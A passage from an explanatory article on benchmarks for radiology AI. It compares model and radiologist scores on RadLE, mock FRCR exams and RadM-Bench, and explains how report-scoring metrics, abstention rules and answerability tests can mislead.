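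Datta and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-5 produced and sorted its mistakes by type. In perceptual errors, the model missed something visible, reported something absent, or put a finding in the wrong place. One image showed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder. GPT-5 overlooked it, described cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed an inherited cystic disease. In interpretive errors, it described the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 also contradicted itself, as when it listed signs of overinflated lungs on an X-ray and then called the X-ray normal. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer, so these categories may not explain why the errors occurred.

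More reasoning hardly helped. In a separate run through OpenAI's API, GPT-5 scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while the average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds. This is what one would expect if the model misreads the image at the start, for example by seeing a cyst that isn't there, because longer reasoning would not correct that error.

Two months later the lab repeated the test with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the model scored 51% through the website and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. For example, it correctly identified an inflamed appendix that GPT-5 had mistaken for an intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next.

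The claim in that title depends on the trainees' score of 45%, which the lab's own figures cast doubt on. The September paper gives the trainees' scores by type of image as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average 56%, and the breakdown by body region gives about 55%. The same calculation almost exactly reproduces the overall scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the mismatch affects the trainees in particular. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro was a few points behind the trainees on the website run and level with them on the other. Either way, the models' improvement from 30% to more than 50% within one autumn is large.

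### Version 2.0 and the value of "I don't know"

Under the first version's prompt, models had to give a single diagnosis and could not express uncertainty. Many tests work this way, but a radiologist held to the same rule would be dangerous. For version 2.0, from July 2026, the lab changed the scoring to let models decline to answer.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a new test of 200 cases, which a lab gave to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. At high confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

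Suppose a model stakes w points on an answer that has a probability p of being right. It gains w with probability p and loses w with probability 1 − p, so on average it gains

p × w − (1 − p) × w = (2p − 1) × w

If a right answer gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, answering with a 90% chance of being right gains 8 points on average, a 60% chance gains 2, and a 40% chance loses 2. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

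Two invented models show the effect over 200 cases, with 10 points at stake each time.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy over all cases | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 1,200 − 800 = 400 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40% | 800 − 200 = 600 |

An ordinary accuracy test would rank A well above B. B scores higher here because it is right on four of every five cases it answers. The two could be the same model with different instructions. In that case, B skipped 100 cases on which A got 40 right and 60 wrong, so it gave up 400 points and avoided losing 600.

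Abstaining helps only if the model abstains on cases it is likely to get wrong. If A abstained on 100 cases picked at random, it would on average get 60 of the rest right and 40 wrong, and score 200, half its earlier score. A good result on RadLE 2.0 therefore requires both skill at reading images and some ability to tell which readings are doubtful.

The two kinds of ability do not always go together, and the lab publishes three rankings with three different winners:

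- Claude Fable 5 led on confidence-weighted points, the main measure.
- Gemini 3 Pro led on plain accuracy, where the best models came close to the radiologists.
- Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, led on an index of how well a model recognises the cases it should hand to a specialist.

A department that wants a second opinion on every scan might reasonably start from the accuracy ranking, since a radiologist will look at each case anyway. A department that wants software to clear some scans without a radiologist needs the other two rankings. For a reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence, the gap between 758 points and the radiologists' 988.7 corresponds to the difference between about 69% and 75% accuracy. The real readers abstained and varied their confidence, so these percentages are not their accuracies.

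The scoring rule encourages overconfidence if gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, because the average gain then grows in proportion to the stake whenever p is above one half. A model that estimates a 55% chance of being right does best by claiming full confidence. Abstaining is still the best choice below 50%, but above that point a model scores lower on average if it honestly reports moderate confidence. A test can fix this by making the penalty grow faster than the reward. In this invented scheme, a low-confidence answer earns 1 point or loses nothing, a medium one earns or loses 2, and a high one earns 3 or loses 6. The table shows the average gain.

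| Chance of being right | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.50** | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | **2.10** |

The best choice, in bold, now changes with the real chance of being right, so a model gains by reporting its confidence accurately.

The 50% threshold is also a choice, and it may not be the right one for a hospital. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when p is above c / (1 + c). If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a correct reading is good, the threshold would be 90%. Abstaining takes up a radiologist's time, and it protects the patient only if someone reads the case.

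According to The Decoder, many models would have done better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same behavior in MedGemma, which never chose "none of the above" when asked to rate mammograms but given an unrelated picture.

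Abstention can work well in practice. Dutch researchers applied an AI system for screening mammograms to more than 40,000 past examinations and used its uncertainty to decide which ones radiologists needed to read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that this cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of women recalled or cancers found. That system was built to read mammograms, though, and a chatbot's confidence ratings may not be as reliable. Readers still respond to how a model presents its answers. In a chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, well-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones.

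### Tests modelled on the British radiology examination

In the same month as RadLE 2.0, Harrison.ai, which makes AI software for radiology, reported nearly the opposite result for specialised models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's latest model, which reads X-rays and mammograms and was trained on about 6.5 million imaging studies. The company tested the model itself, on an examination it had put together.

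The examination imitates the final part of the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), which radiologists in the UK take to qualify. The real papers are not public, so the company built its own from cases that it had not used for training. There were two formats:

- Rapid Reporting, which the college retired in 2025, has 30 X-rays to read in 35 minutes, about half of them normal. Each fully correct answer earns 2 points, and the pass mark is 54 out of 60, so a candidate can afford three mistakes.
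- Short Cases, its replacement, has 25 abnormal X-rays per sheet. Candidates write a report on each for up to 5 marks, giving a maximum of 125. In the company's version, a language model did the marking.

| Model | Rapid sheets passed (of 70) | Short Case sheets passed (of 16) | Median Short Case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ (working with other tools) | 11 | 10 | 86.5 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 17 | 8 | 73.5 |
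| Harrison.Rad 1 | 7 | 8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |

No general-purpose model passed any sheet, and neither did MedGemma, a medical model. Even Harrison.Rad 1.5 failed three quarters of the Rapid sheets. Mall and colleagues put the first-attempt pass rate for human candidates on the Rapid exam at 40% to 59%.

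A pass rate exaggerates differences between readers. If every case were equally hard, a reader's chance of making no more than three mistakes in 30 would depend on accuracy like this:

| Accuracy per case | Chance of passing a Rapid sheet |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 85% | 32% |
| 90% | 65% |

A model that reads 70% of the cases correctly has a roughly even chance of passing none of the 70 sheets, the same result as a model that gets every case wrong. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 17 sheets (24%), which corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. The difference between 70% and 83% accuracy matters to patients, but it is smaller than the difference between passing zero sheets and passing 17 suggests.

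The Short Cases use a pass mark set by the Angoff method, a standard procedure for professional examinations. Experts imagine a candidate who is barely good enough to qualify, and estimate how many marks that candidate would get on each question. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each question. Here is an invented example with three cases and three judges.

| Case | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
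|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious wrist fracture | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Small collapsed lung | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Faint bone tumour | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| **Pass mark (out of 15)** | | | | **8.7** |

The judges look at each case, so a sheet with harder cases gets a lower pass mark and no candidate fails because of an unlucky selection of cases. The method depends on how each judge pictures the borderline candidate, so different judges can set quite different pass marks.

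The company's estimated pass marks averaged 73.2 out of 125, or about 59%, and its own radiologists spot-checked them. Human experts set a lower cut-off of around 50%. GPT-5.4 would probably still have failed most sheets by that standard, since it averaged 44.6, or 36%. The Harrison.Rad models might have passed more sheets.

Several choices in the test worked against the general-purpose models and could have lowered their scores by an unknown amount. The company turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude Opus 4.7's answers to 100 tokens, or about 75 words, although Short Cases ask for a written description of the findings. It tested Google's Flash model, which is built for speed.

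The format of the question mattered even more. Mall and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions, including 13,390 that asked for a diagnosis. Harrison.Rad 1.5 got 82.0% of those right, MedGemma 27B 79.3% and GPT-5.4 77.6%. On questions about which side an abnormality was on, GPT-5.4 led with 88.2% against 85.4%. MedGemma was within three percentage points of the best model when it could pick the diagnosis from a list, but got a median of 18 marks out of 125 when it had to describe the X-ray itself.

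### Why the two tests disagree about specialised models

Harrison.ai's results suggest that radiology training is a large advantage, but medical models trailed the leading general-purpose models on RadLE 2.0. The results differ partly because "medical" covers both models trained on medicine in general and models trained specifically on radiology. MedGemma, which was trained on medicine in general, also did worse than GPT-5.4 on Harrison.ai's Short Cases. Only the Harrison.Rad models, trained on millions of radiology studies, came out ahead. Both results could hold if broad medical training does little to help models read images, while very large amounts of radiology data help a lot.

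The tests also differ in several other ways that could each change the order:

- **Images.** Harrison.ai tested X-rays, the kind of image its model was built for. Three quarters of the cases in the first version of RadLE were CT or MRI images.
- **Competitors.** RadLE 2.0 included stronger general-purpose models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.
- **Penalties.** On the FRCR sheets a wrong answer costs nothing beyond the lost marks, so a model that always guesses does no worse than one that abstains. MedGemma's reply to one X-ray, "Cannot be determined from this image", simply counted as wrong. On RadLE 2.0 the same reply would have beaten a confident mistake.
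- **Interests.** The CRASH Lab declared no involvement in developing the models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI that it first tested. Harrison.ai wants to show that its approach works.

The penalties probably explain some of the medical models' poor results on RadLE 2.0, because those models answered almost everything. They can't explain Harrison.ai's result, because the general-purpose models faced no penalties in that test. To find out how much radiology training adds, an outside group could give Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the strongest general-purpose models the same X-rays, run each with its developer's recommended settings, and have the same radiologists mark the answers with and without penalties. Until then, a hospital has reason to include a radiology-trained model in its own trial, but not to assume that it will perform best.

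### Whole scans and ordinary patients

Both FRCR formats and RadLE version 1 present preselected images. In a CT scan with hundreds of slices, choosing the right image is a large part of finding the disease. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadM-Bench, which tests how much preselecting images helps models. Wu, Wu and colleagues are a different group from the NOHARM team.

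The benchmark has 720 cases, split evenly across nine areas of radiology. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection, and half are routine cases from a hospital in China, with patient histories in Chinese. The researchers gave ten models the history alone, then the history with a few key images that a radiologist had picked. For the Chinese cases, they also supplied whole CT or MRI scans as video, either complete at ten frames per second or thinned to two.

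Each model listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists marked each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for completeness. The first diagnosis kept its full mark, the second kept 80%, and so on down to 20% for the fifth. The case score was the highest of the five weighted marks. A complete diagnosis (3 marks) in second place therefore scored 2.4, more than a partial diagnosis (2 marks) in first place.

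| Model | Teaching cases, key images | Routine cases, key images | Routine cases, whole scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

All eight models that could process the complete scans did 5% to 31% worse with them than with the key images, although the scans contained more information. Wu and colleagues think the models cannot tell which slices matter. For the man with the cough, a radiologist who picks out the slice with the nodule has already found the nodule, and a model that then says "possible lung cancer" has done the easier part of the diagnosis. Even the whole scans contained a hint, because a radiologist had chosen the grey settings that best showed the disease.

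The video format may also have hurt the models. Compression loses detail, the greys were cut to 256 shades, and the models could not scroll back or change the settings as a radiologist would. The results apply to models given scans as video, and all ten models tested are now old.

The models were also more erratic than their average scores suggest. When given complete scans instead of key images, GPT-4o improved on 31% of cases and got worse on 36%, but its average score fell by only about 0.08 points.

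On the teaching cases, o3 led GPT-4o by 0.33 points and InternVL3-78B, an open Chinese model, by 0.66. On the routine cases those leads shrank to 0.02 and 0.04, and Gemini 2 Flash, an older model without extended reasoning, came first. A hospital that paid for o3 because of its teaching-case scores would have gained almost no advantage over GPT-4o or InternVL3-78B on ordinary patients.

Wu and colleagues could not establish why the models did better on the teaching cases than on the routine ones. The teaching cases have been on the internet for years, so the models may have trained on them. Rare diseases also make up 46% of the teaching cases but 9% of the routine ones, and all ten models did better on the rare diseases when they had key images. Teaching collections tend to show rare diseases in their most typical form, which makes them easier to recognise despite their rarity.

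Language seems a less likely explanation. When the researchers translated the Chinese histories into English, all ten models did worse, including those trained mostly on English. Translation can lose details, so the test does not prove that the models read Chinese as well as English, but it gives no evidence that the Chinese histories hurt their performance.

On the radiology benchmark's routine cases, o3 scored 0.59 with the patient's history alone and 0.79 with the key images as well. It could therefore get about three quarters of its score without seeing the scan.

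Models designed for three-dimensional scans might do better than those that take video as input. Agrawal and colleagues trained Pillar-0 on more than 150,000 CT and MRI examinations, using the full volume and several greyscale settings at once. They tested it on 366 findings and compared it with other medical models by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 50.

| Type of scan | Pillar-0 | MedGemma |
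|---|---|---|
| Abdomen and pelvis CT | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| Chest CT | 88.0 | 80.2 |
| Head CT | 90.1 | 80.2 |
| Breast MRI | 82.9 | 67.1 |

Pillar-0's developers ran this test themselves, on scans from the hospital system that supplied the training data. On abdominal scans from Stanford, Pillar-0 scored 82.2 and MedGemma 72.6. Both scored lower than at the first hospital system, but Pillar-0's lead grew slightly, from 8.5 points to 9.6. These scores can't be compared directly with diagnostic scores on RadM-Bench or RadLE, because Pillar-0 only estimates the probability of each finding on a fixed list. A person or another model still has to decide which findings matter and write the report.

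## Testing models on radiology reports and other text

Radiology reports are harder to score than diagnoses because two radiologists can describe the same scan correctly in quite different words. The usual method is to compare a model's draft with a reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same scan. Radiologists don't have time to compare thousands of pairs, so developers use programs to do it. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that the traditional programs can give high scores to fluent drafts that put a finding on the wrong side of the body or leave out a qualifier.

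### Why counting shared words fails

Suppose a radiologist wrote: "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion." A pneumothorax is air around the lung, which makes it collapse, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung. Two models write drafts:

- Draft A: "No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion."
- Draft B: "No collapsed lung. A little fluid around the left lung."

Draft A shares five of the reference's six words, but a doctor who relied on it would examine the wrong side of the chest. Draft B is correct but shares only "no" and "left" with the reference.

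F1, a common overlap score, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Draft A scores 2 × 5 / 12 = 0.83 and Draft B scores 2 × 2 / 16 = 0.25. BLEU-2, a measure from machine translation, uses pairs of neighbouring words. Three of Draft A's five pairs appear in the reference, and none of Draft B's nine do.

BERTScore matches words by meaning, using a language model's numerical representation of each word. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which could score high on BERTScore and low on BLEU. The review adds that BERTScore does not account for factual accuracy. "Left" and "right" occur in the same kinds of sentences, so a measure of this type is unlikely to lower Draft A's score much.

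### Matching findings instead of words

CheXbert is a program that reads a report and labels 14 common chest observations, such as pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Comparing the labels of two reports ignores differences in wording, but the labels do not record which side of the chest an observation is on. A draft that puts a pleural effusion on the wrong side can therefore get a perfect score, as can a draft that correctly calls it "fluid around the lung", if CheXbert understands that phrase.

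According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, RadGraph turns each report into a network of clinical entities and the relations between them. RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for matching entities and one for matching relations.

The reference contains five entities: "pneumothorax" (labelled absent), "small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion". It also contains three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "effusion" is located at "pleural", and "left" modifies "pleural". Draft A matches four of the five entities and two of the three relations, so it scores (0.80 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.73. Draft B has six entities, of which only "left" matches, and no matching relations, so it scores 0.09. RadGraph matches entities by their text, so it misses synonyms, as the word counts do.

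RadCliQ combines several measures into one. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, its ingredients are BLEU, BERTScore, the CheXbert comparison and RadGraph F1. Its developers fitted the weights so that the result predicts how many errors radiologists would count. An early version used only two ingredients:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

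Both scores are first rescaled so that an average report gets 0 and one standard deviation counts as 1. The predicted number of errors is 1.64 for an average report and 0.56 for a report one standard deviation better on both scores. Even with well-chosen weights, Draft B scores worse than Draft A, because Draft A has the higher BLEU and RadGraph F1 scores and the CheXbert labels are tied.

### Counting errors with a language model

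Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had a language model compare the two reports and list the findings that match and the errors. It looks for six kinds of error:

- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a mention of a comparison that the reference does not contain
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

The GREEN score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and clinically significant errors. Draft A has one match and one location error, so it scores 1/2. Draft B has two matches and no errors, so it scores 1.

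GREEN therefore ranks the two drafts correctly if its language model detects the wrong side. If the model missed that error, Draft A would also score 1. GREEN is weakest on location, the only error type on which its counts were further from the radiologists' average than those of GPT-4 and each of six individual radiologists. The model learned from 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had annotated, and it is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

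### Scoring a draft without a reference

When a hospital uses a model to draft reports, no reference exists yet, because writing the report is the model's job. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, proposed comparing the draft with the X-ray itself. Their measure has three steps:

1. MedGemma 27B estimates the probability of each of 69 findings from the X-ray. It answers both "Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?", which stops a model that answers yes to everything from looking confident. A second model writes five descriptions of the X-ray, and repeated mentions of a finding can raise its probability.
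2. GPT-4o mini reads the draft and records whether it reports each finding, rules it out or doesn't mention it.
3. A formula compares the two. If p is the probability from the X-ray, reporting the finding earns p − 0.75, ruling it out earns 0.25 − p, and not mentioning it earns 0.

These numbers come from the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the truth. Reporting a finding that is present with probability p counts as a forecast of 100%, with an expected penalty of 1 − p. Omitting it counts as a forecast of 50%, with a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the finding is present. Reporting therefore scores 0.25 − (1 − p), or p − 0.75, relative to omitting the finding. If the X-ray suggests an effusion with 90% probability, a draft that reports it gains 0.15 and a draft that rules it out loses 0.65. RadRef gives more weight to findings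 that bear on the reason for the examination, and divides the total by the best score possible for that X-ray.

RadRef does not score side, severity or change over time, so Drafts A and B tie. The scores below were calculated by hand, assuming that each program parses the drafts correctly.

| Measure | Draft A (wrong side) | Draft B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Shared word pairs | 0.60 | 0.00 |
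| RadGraph F1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| CheXbert labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| RadRef | tie | tie |

RadRef also depends heavily on the model that looks at the X-ray. With MedGemma 27B, it agreed with radiologists on 73.1% of the pairs in which it gave the two reports different scores. With the smaller MedGemma 4B, it agreed on only 43.3%, which is worse than chance. Even with the larger model, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, the score of an empty report. MedGemma 27B described X-rays poorly in Harrison.ai's tests, so a low RadRef score may mean that the grader misread the image.

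### How well the scores agree with radiologists

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from one small dataset, ReXVal. It has 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 reports. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between each measure and the radiologists' total error counts across all the reports. Schwartz and colleagues compared only reports on the same X-ray, and counted only false and missed findings. Their comparison includes *CRIMSON* (2026), which also relies on a language model.

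| Measure | All 200 reports together | Reports on the same X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | – |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| RadRef | – | 0.35 |
| CRIMSON | – | 0.48 |

ROUGE-L's correlation with error count falls from 0.56 to about zero, probably because of report length. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a correlation of 0.55 with error count in the pooled data. Longer reports usually describe more complicated chests, which leave more room for error. The second column is the relevant one for a hospital choosing between two drafts for the same patient, and the word-based measures are close to useless there.

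The second column may slightly understate how well the older measures perform. The candidate reports in ReXVal are real reports on other patients, and the dataset's creators picked each one because it scored highly on BLEU, BERTScore, the CheXbert comparison or RadGraph F1. If the report with the best BLEU score for an X-ray has many errors, this selection makes BLEU look worse than it is. The pooled figures also contain a discrepancy, since Ostmeier and colleagues give RadGraph F1 as 0.57 in a table and 0.47 in their text.

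Radiologists do not agree closely with one another. In a study of 100 X-rays, Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists count the missed findings in a model's report and in the original. Kendall's tau was 0.39 between the two radiologists and 0.30 between RadRef and their average. Ostmeier and colleagues asked two radiologists which of two drafts they preferred. Where the two agreed, the GREEN score picked the same draft 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%), so it may have done no better than chance.

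### Reports that say nothing, or always say "normal"

Another way to check a measure is to have it score an empty report. Schwartz and colleagues did this for 150 X-rays and counted how often the empty report scored higher than one written by MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. They counted each tie as half.

| Measure | Empty report scored higher |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 90.7% |
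| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| BLEU | 1.0% |

CRIMSON agreed most closely with the radiologists, yet it scored the empty report above MAIRA-2's more than half the time. That could sometimes be reasonable, since a badly wrong report may be worse than none, but training a model to maximise CRIMSON might produce one that writes very little. BLEU does well on this test only because an empty report shares no words with the reference report.

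*RadMatch* (2026) compared models with a fixed text that describes a normal chest. The error score adds up missed and false findings, so lower is better. On IU-Xray, a public collection of chest X-rays, MAIRA-2 scored 0.369 and the fixed text 0.381, a difference well within the margin of error. Three other models, including the 32-billion-parameter version of the medical model Lingshu, did worse than the fixed text.

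The fixed text does well on IU-Xray because most X-rays in that collection have little to report. An empty report misses every finding, so its score is the average number of findings per study, which is 0.65 for IU-Xray and 2.86 for MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. A department that tested report-writing software on cases like those in IU-Xray might buy a product that calls nearly everything normal, even an X-ray that shows a nodule.

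### The ReXrank leaderboard

ReXrank is a public ranking of models that write chest X-ray reports. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ReXrank*, describe its four test sets:

| Test set | Studies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient | 10,000 | 67 medical sites in the US; not public |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2,347 | One hospital in Boston |
| IU-Xray | 590 | Public collection |
| CheXpert Plus | 200 | Public collection |

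The hidden set matters because developers can train on public reports. ReXrank reports eight measures, including BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GREEN, and ranks models mainly by 1/RadCliQ, so higher scores are better. A drawback is that RadCliQ favours drafts whose wording resembles the reference. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), which follows ReXrank's protocol, gives its model one key image per study, usually the frontal view. A radiologist would normally also look at any side view and earlier X-rays.

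The leaderboard launched with 16 models. MedVersa, a medical model, came first on ReXGradient (0.98) and MIMIC-CXR (0.92) but only fourth on CheXpert Plus (0.72), so the best model depended on the hospital. It consistently beat the only leading general-purpose model in the ranking, which Zhang and colleagues list as GPT-4V, although they ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked that model for findings and an impression in a three-sentence prompt with no example reports. MedVersa had trained on MIMIC-CXR reports and learned how such reports are worded, which helps on measures based on similar wording.

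ReXrank accepts new submissions, so its ranking at launch doesn't show which model is best today, and a comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about current general-purpose models. However, later results from Harrison.ai, in which GPT-5.4 failed every mock examination sheet, suggest that general-purpose models still lagged behind specialised ones at describing X-rays in 2026. Specialised models also need much improvement. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (2026), which reports on a competition that ReXrank ran, found that even the top models wrote error-free reports for less than 45% of abnormal X-rays, and that results varied substantially between hospitals.

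The format of the reference reports can also distort the scores. Mall and colleagues tested Harrison.Rad 1.5+ on a larger ReXGradient collection of about 160,000 studies, many of which have reports divided into headed sections. A score that relied on RadGraph to extract the findings worked poorly on these reports. They considered scores from a language model more representative, and these ranked their own model first, at 73.0%, but they write that no automatic evaluator fully captures the quality of a report.

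### What doctors think of AI-written impressions

The impression is the part of a radiology report that doctors rely on most, and a model can write it from the radiologist's findings without seeing the scan. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida. One was the radiologist's original, one came from GPT-4.1, and one came from a model that Rad AI had tuned on two to five years of reports by the four radiologists who wrote the originals. Rad AI sells such software, and its chief medical information officer co-wrote the paper.

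Ten doctors rated the impressions without knowing who or what had written them. The quality ratings in this table, on a scale from 1 to 3, come from three radiologists who had not written any of the reports.

| | Radiologist | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Separate points | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Seconds to write | – | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
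| Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |

Each doctor also picked a favourite for each case. Phadke and colleagues report only the gaps between the shares of picks, but the shares add up to 100%, so readers can calculate them from the gaps.

| Doctors | Preferred the radiologist's | Preferred Rad AI's | Preferred GPT-4.1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologists who wrote the reports | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
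| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

Radiologists clearly disliked GPT-4.1's impressions, mostly because they were long, but did not rate them as less correct. The oncologists, who have to act on the impressions, had no significant preference. They were the only doctors who rated clarity, and they rated GPT-4.1 highest, at 2.92 against 2.76 for Rad AI. Rad AI's press release, *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* (2026), nevertheless claims that general-purpose models fall short in "usability and clarity".

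The study is better evidence about style than about safety. The other radiologists agreed on correctness hardly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03), but agreed moderately well on conciseness (0.67). Length is also relatively easy to change. GPT-4.1's prompt contained over a dozen guidelines for writing impressions but no examples, and a hospital could add some of its own impressions and a word limit to the prompt before concluding that it needs a tuned model.

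Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a model called LLM-RadSum on about 956,000 CT and MRI reports from one hospital. Their August 2025 paper, *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o*, scores impressions by the longest sequence of words shared with the original. On 1,800 reports, LLM-RadSum had a median score of 0.58 and GPT-4o had 0.30. The gap was much smaller when three senior radiologists and two clinicians judged the same reports. More than 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's impressions met their standards, compared with at most 72.2% of GPT-4o's.

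Part of the lead in word overlap therefore probably reflects how the hospital phrases its reports. LLM-RadSum's median score also fell from 0.75 on reports from its own hospital to 0.44 on reports from four others. A hospital that buys such a model will probably need to tune it again on its own reports.

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with much stronger models, and neither study shows how the newer models would perform. Radiologists and the doctors who read their reports may still prefer different things as models improve. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes earlier work in which referring clinicians sometimes found GPT-4's impressions easier to understand than the radiologists'.

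### Questions that a report cannot answer

Hospitals also want models to answer questions about existing reports. Tests of how well models read and summarise radiology reports go back several years. In *RaLEs* (2023), Zambrano Chaves, Bhaskhar and colleagues found that clinical and radiology models beat general ones by only 1.5 points on average. Such averages can hide the errors that matter most. If the man's family doctor asks whether his lymph nodes are enlarged and the report doesn't mention them, the model should say so.

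*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models on 614 questions about 104 reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the referrals without seeing the reports, and 154 of the questions had no answer in the report. For each question, a model had to copy the answer from the report or mark the question as unanswerable.

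This test is usually scored with F1. A model gets 1 for correctly declining to answer, 0 for answering when it should decline or declining when it should answer, and otherwise the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. Models with similar scores made very different mistakes.

| Model | F1 | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
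| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick are 0.007 apart on F1, but Maverick gave nearly twice as many unsupported answers. Their scores are close because Maverick also declined fewer questions that it could have answered. An unsupported answer can mislead a doctor about what the report says, while a needless refusal means the doctor has to read the report. Unsupported answers are the more serious problem when no one will check them.

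Sinha and McDonald then added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, which already had two answerable ones. Twelve of the 13 models answered less often but were no better at telling which questions were answerable. Together they withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions, about three quarters of them good, and gave only 55 fewer false answers. Keeping a model's answer only if enough of the other models also judged the question answerable worked better. This lowered the rate of false answers by 4 percentage points with no detectable loss in F1, but it required running 13 models for each question.

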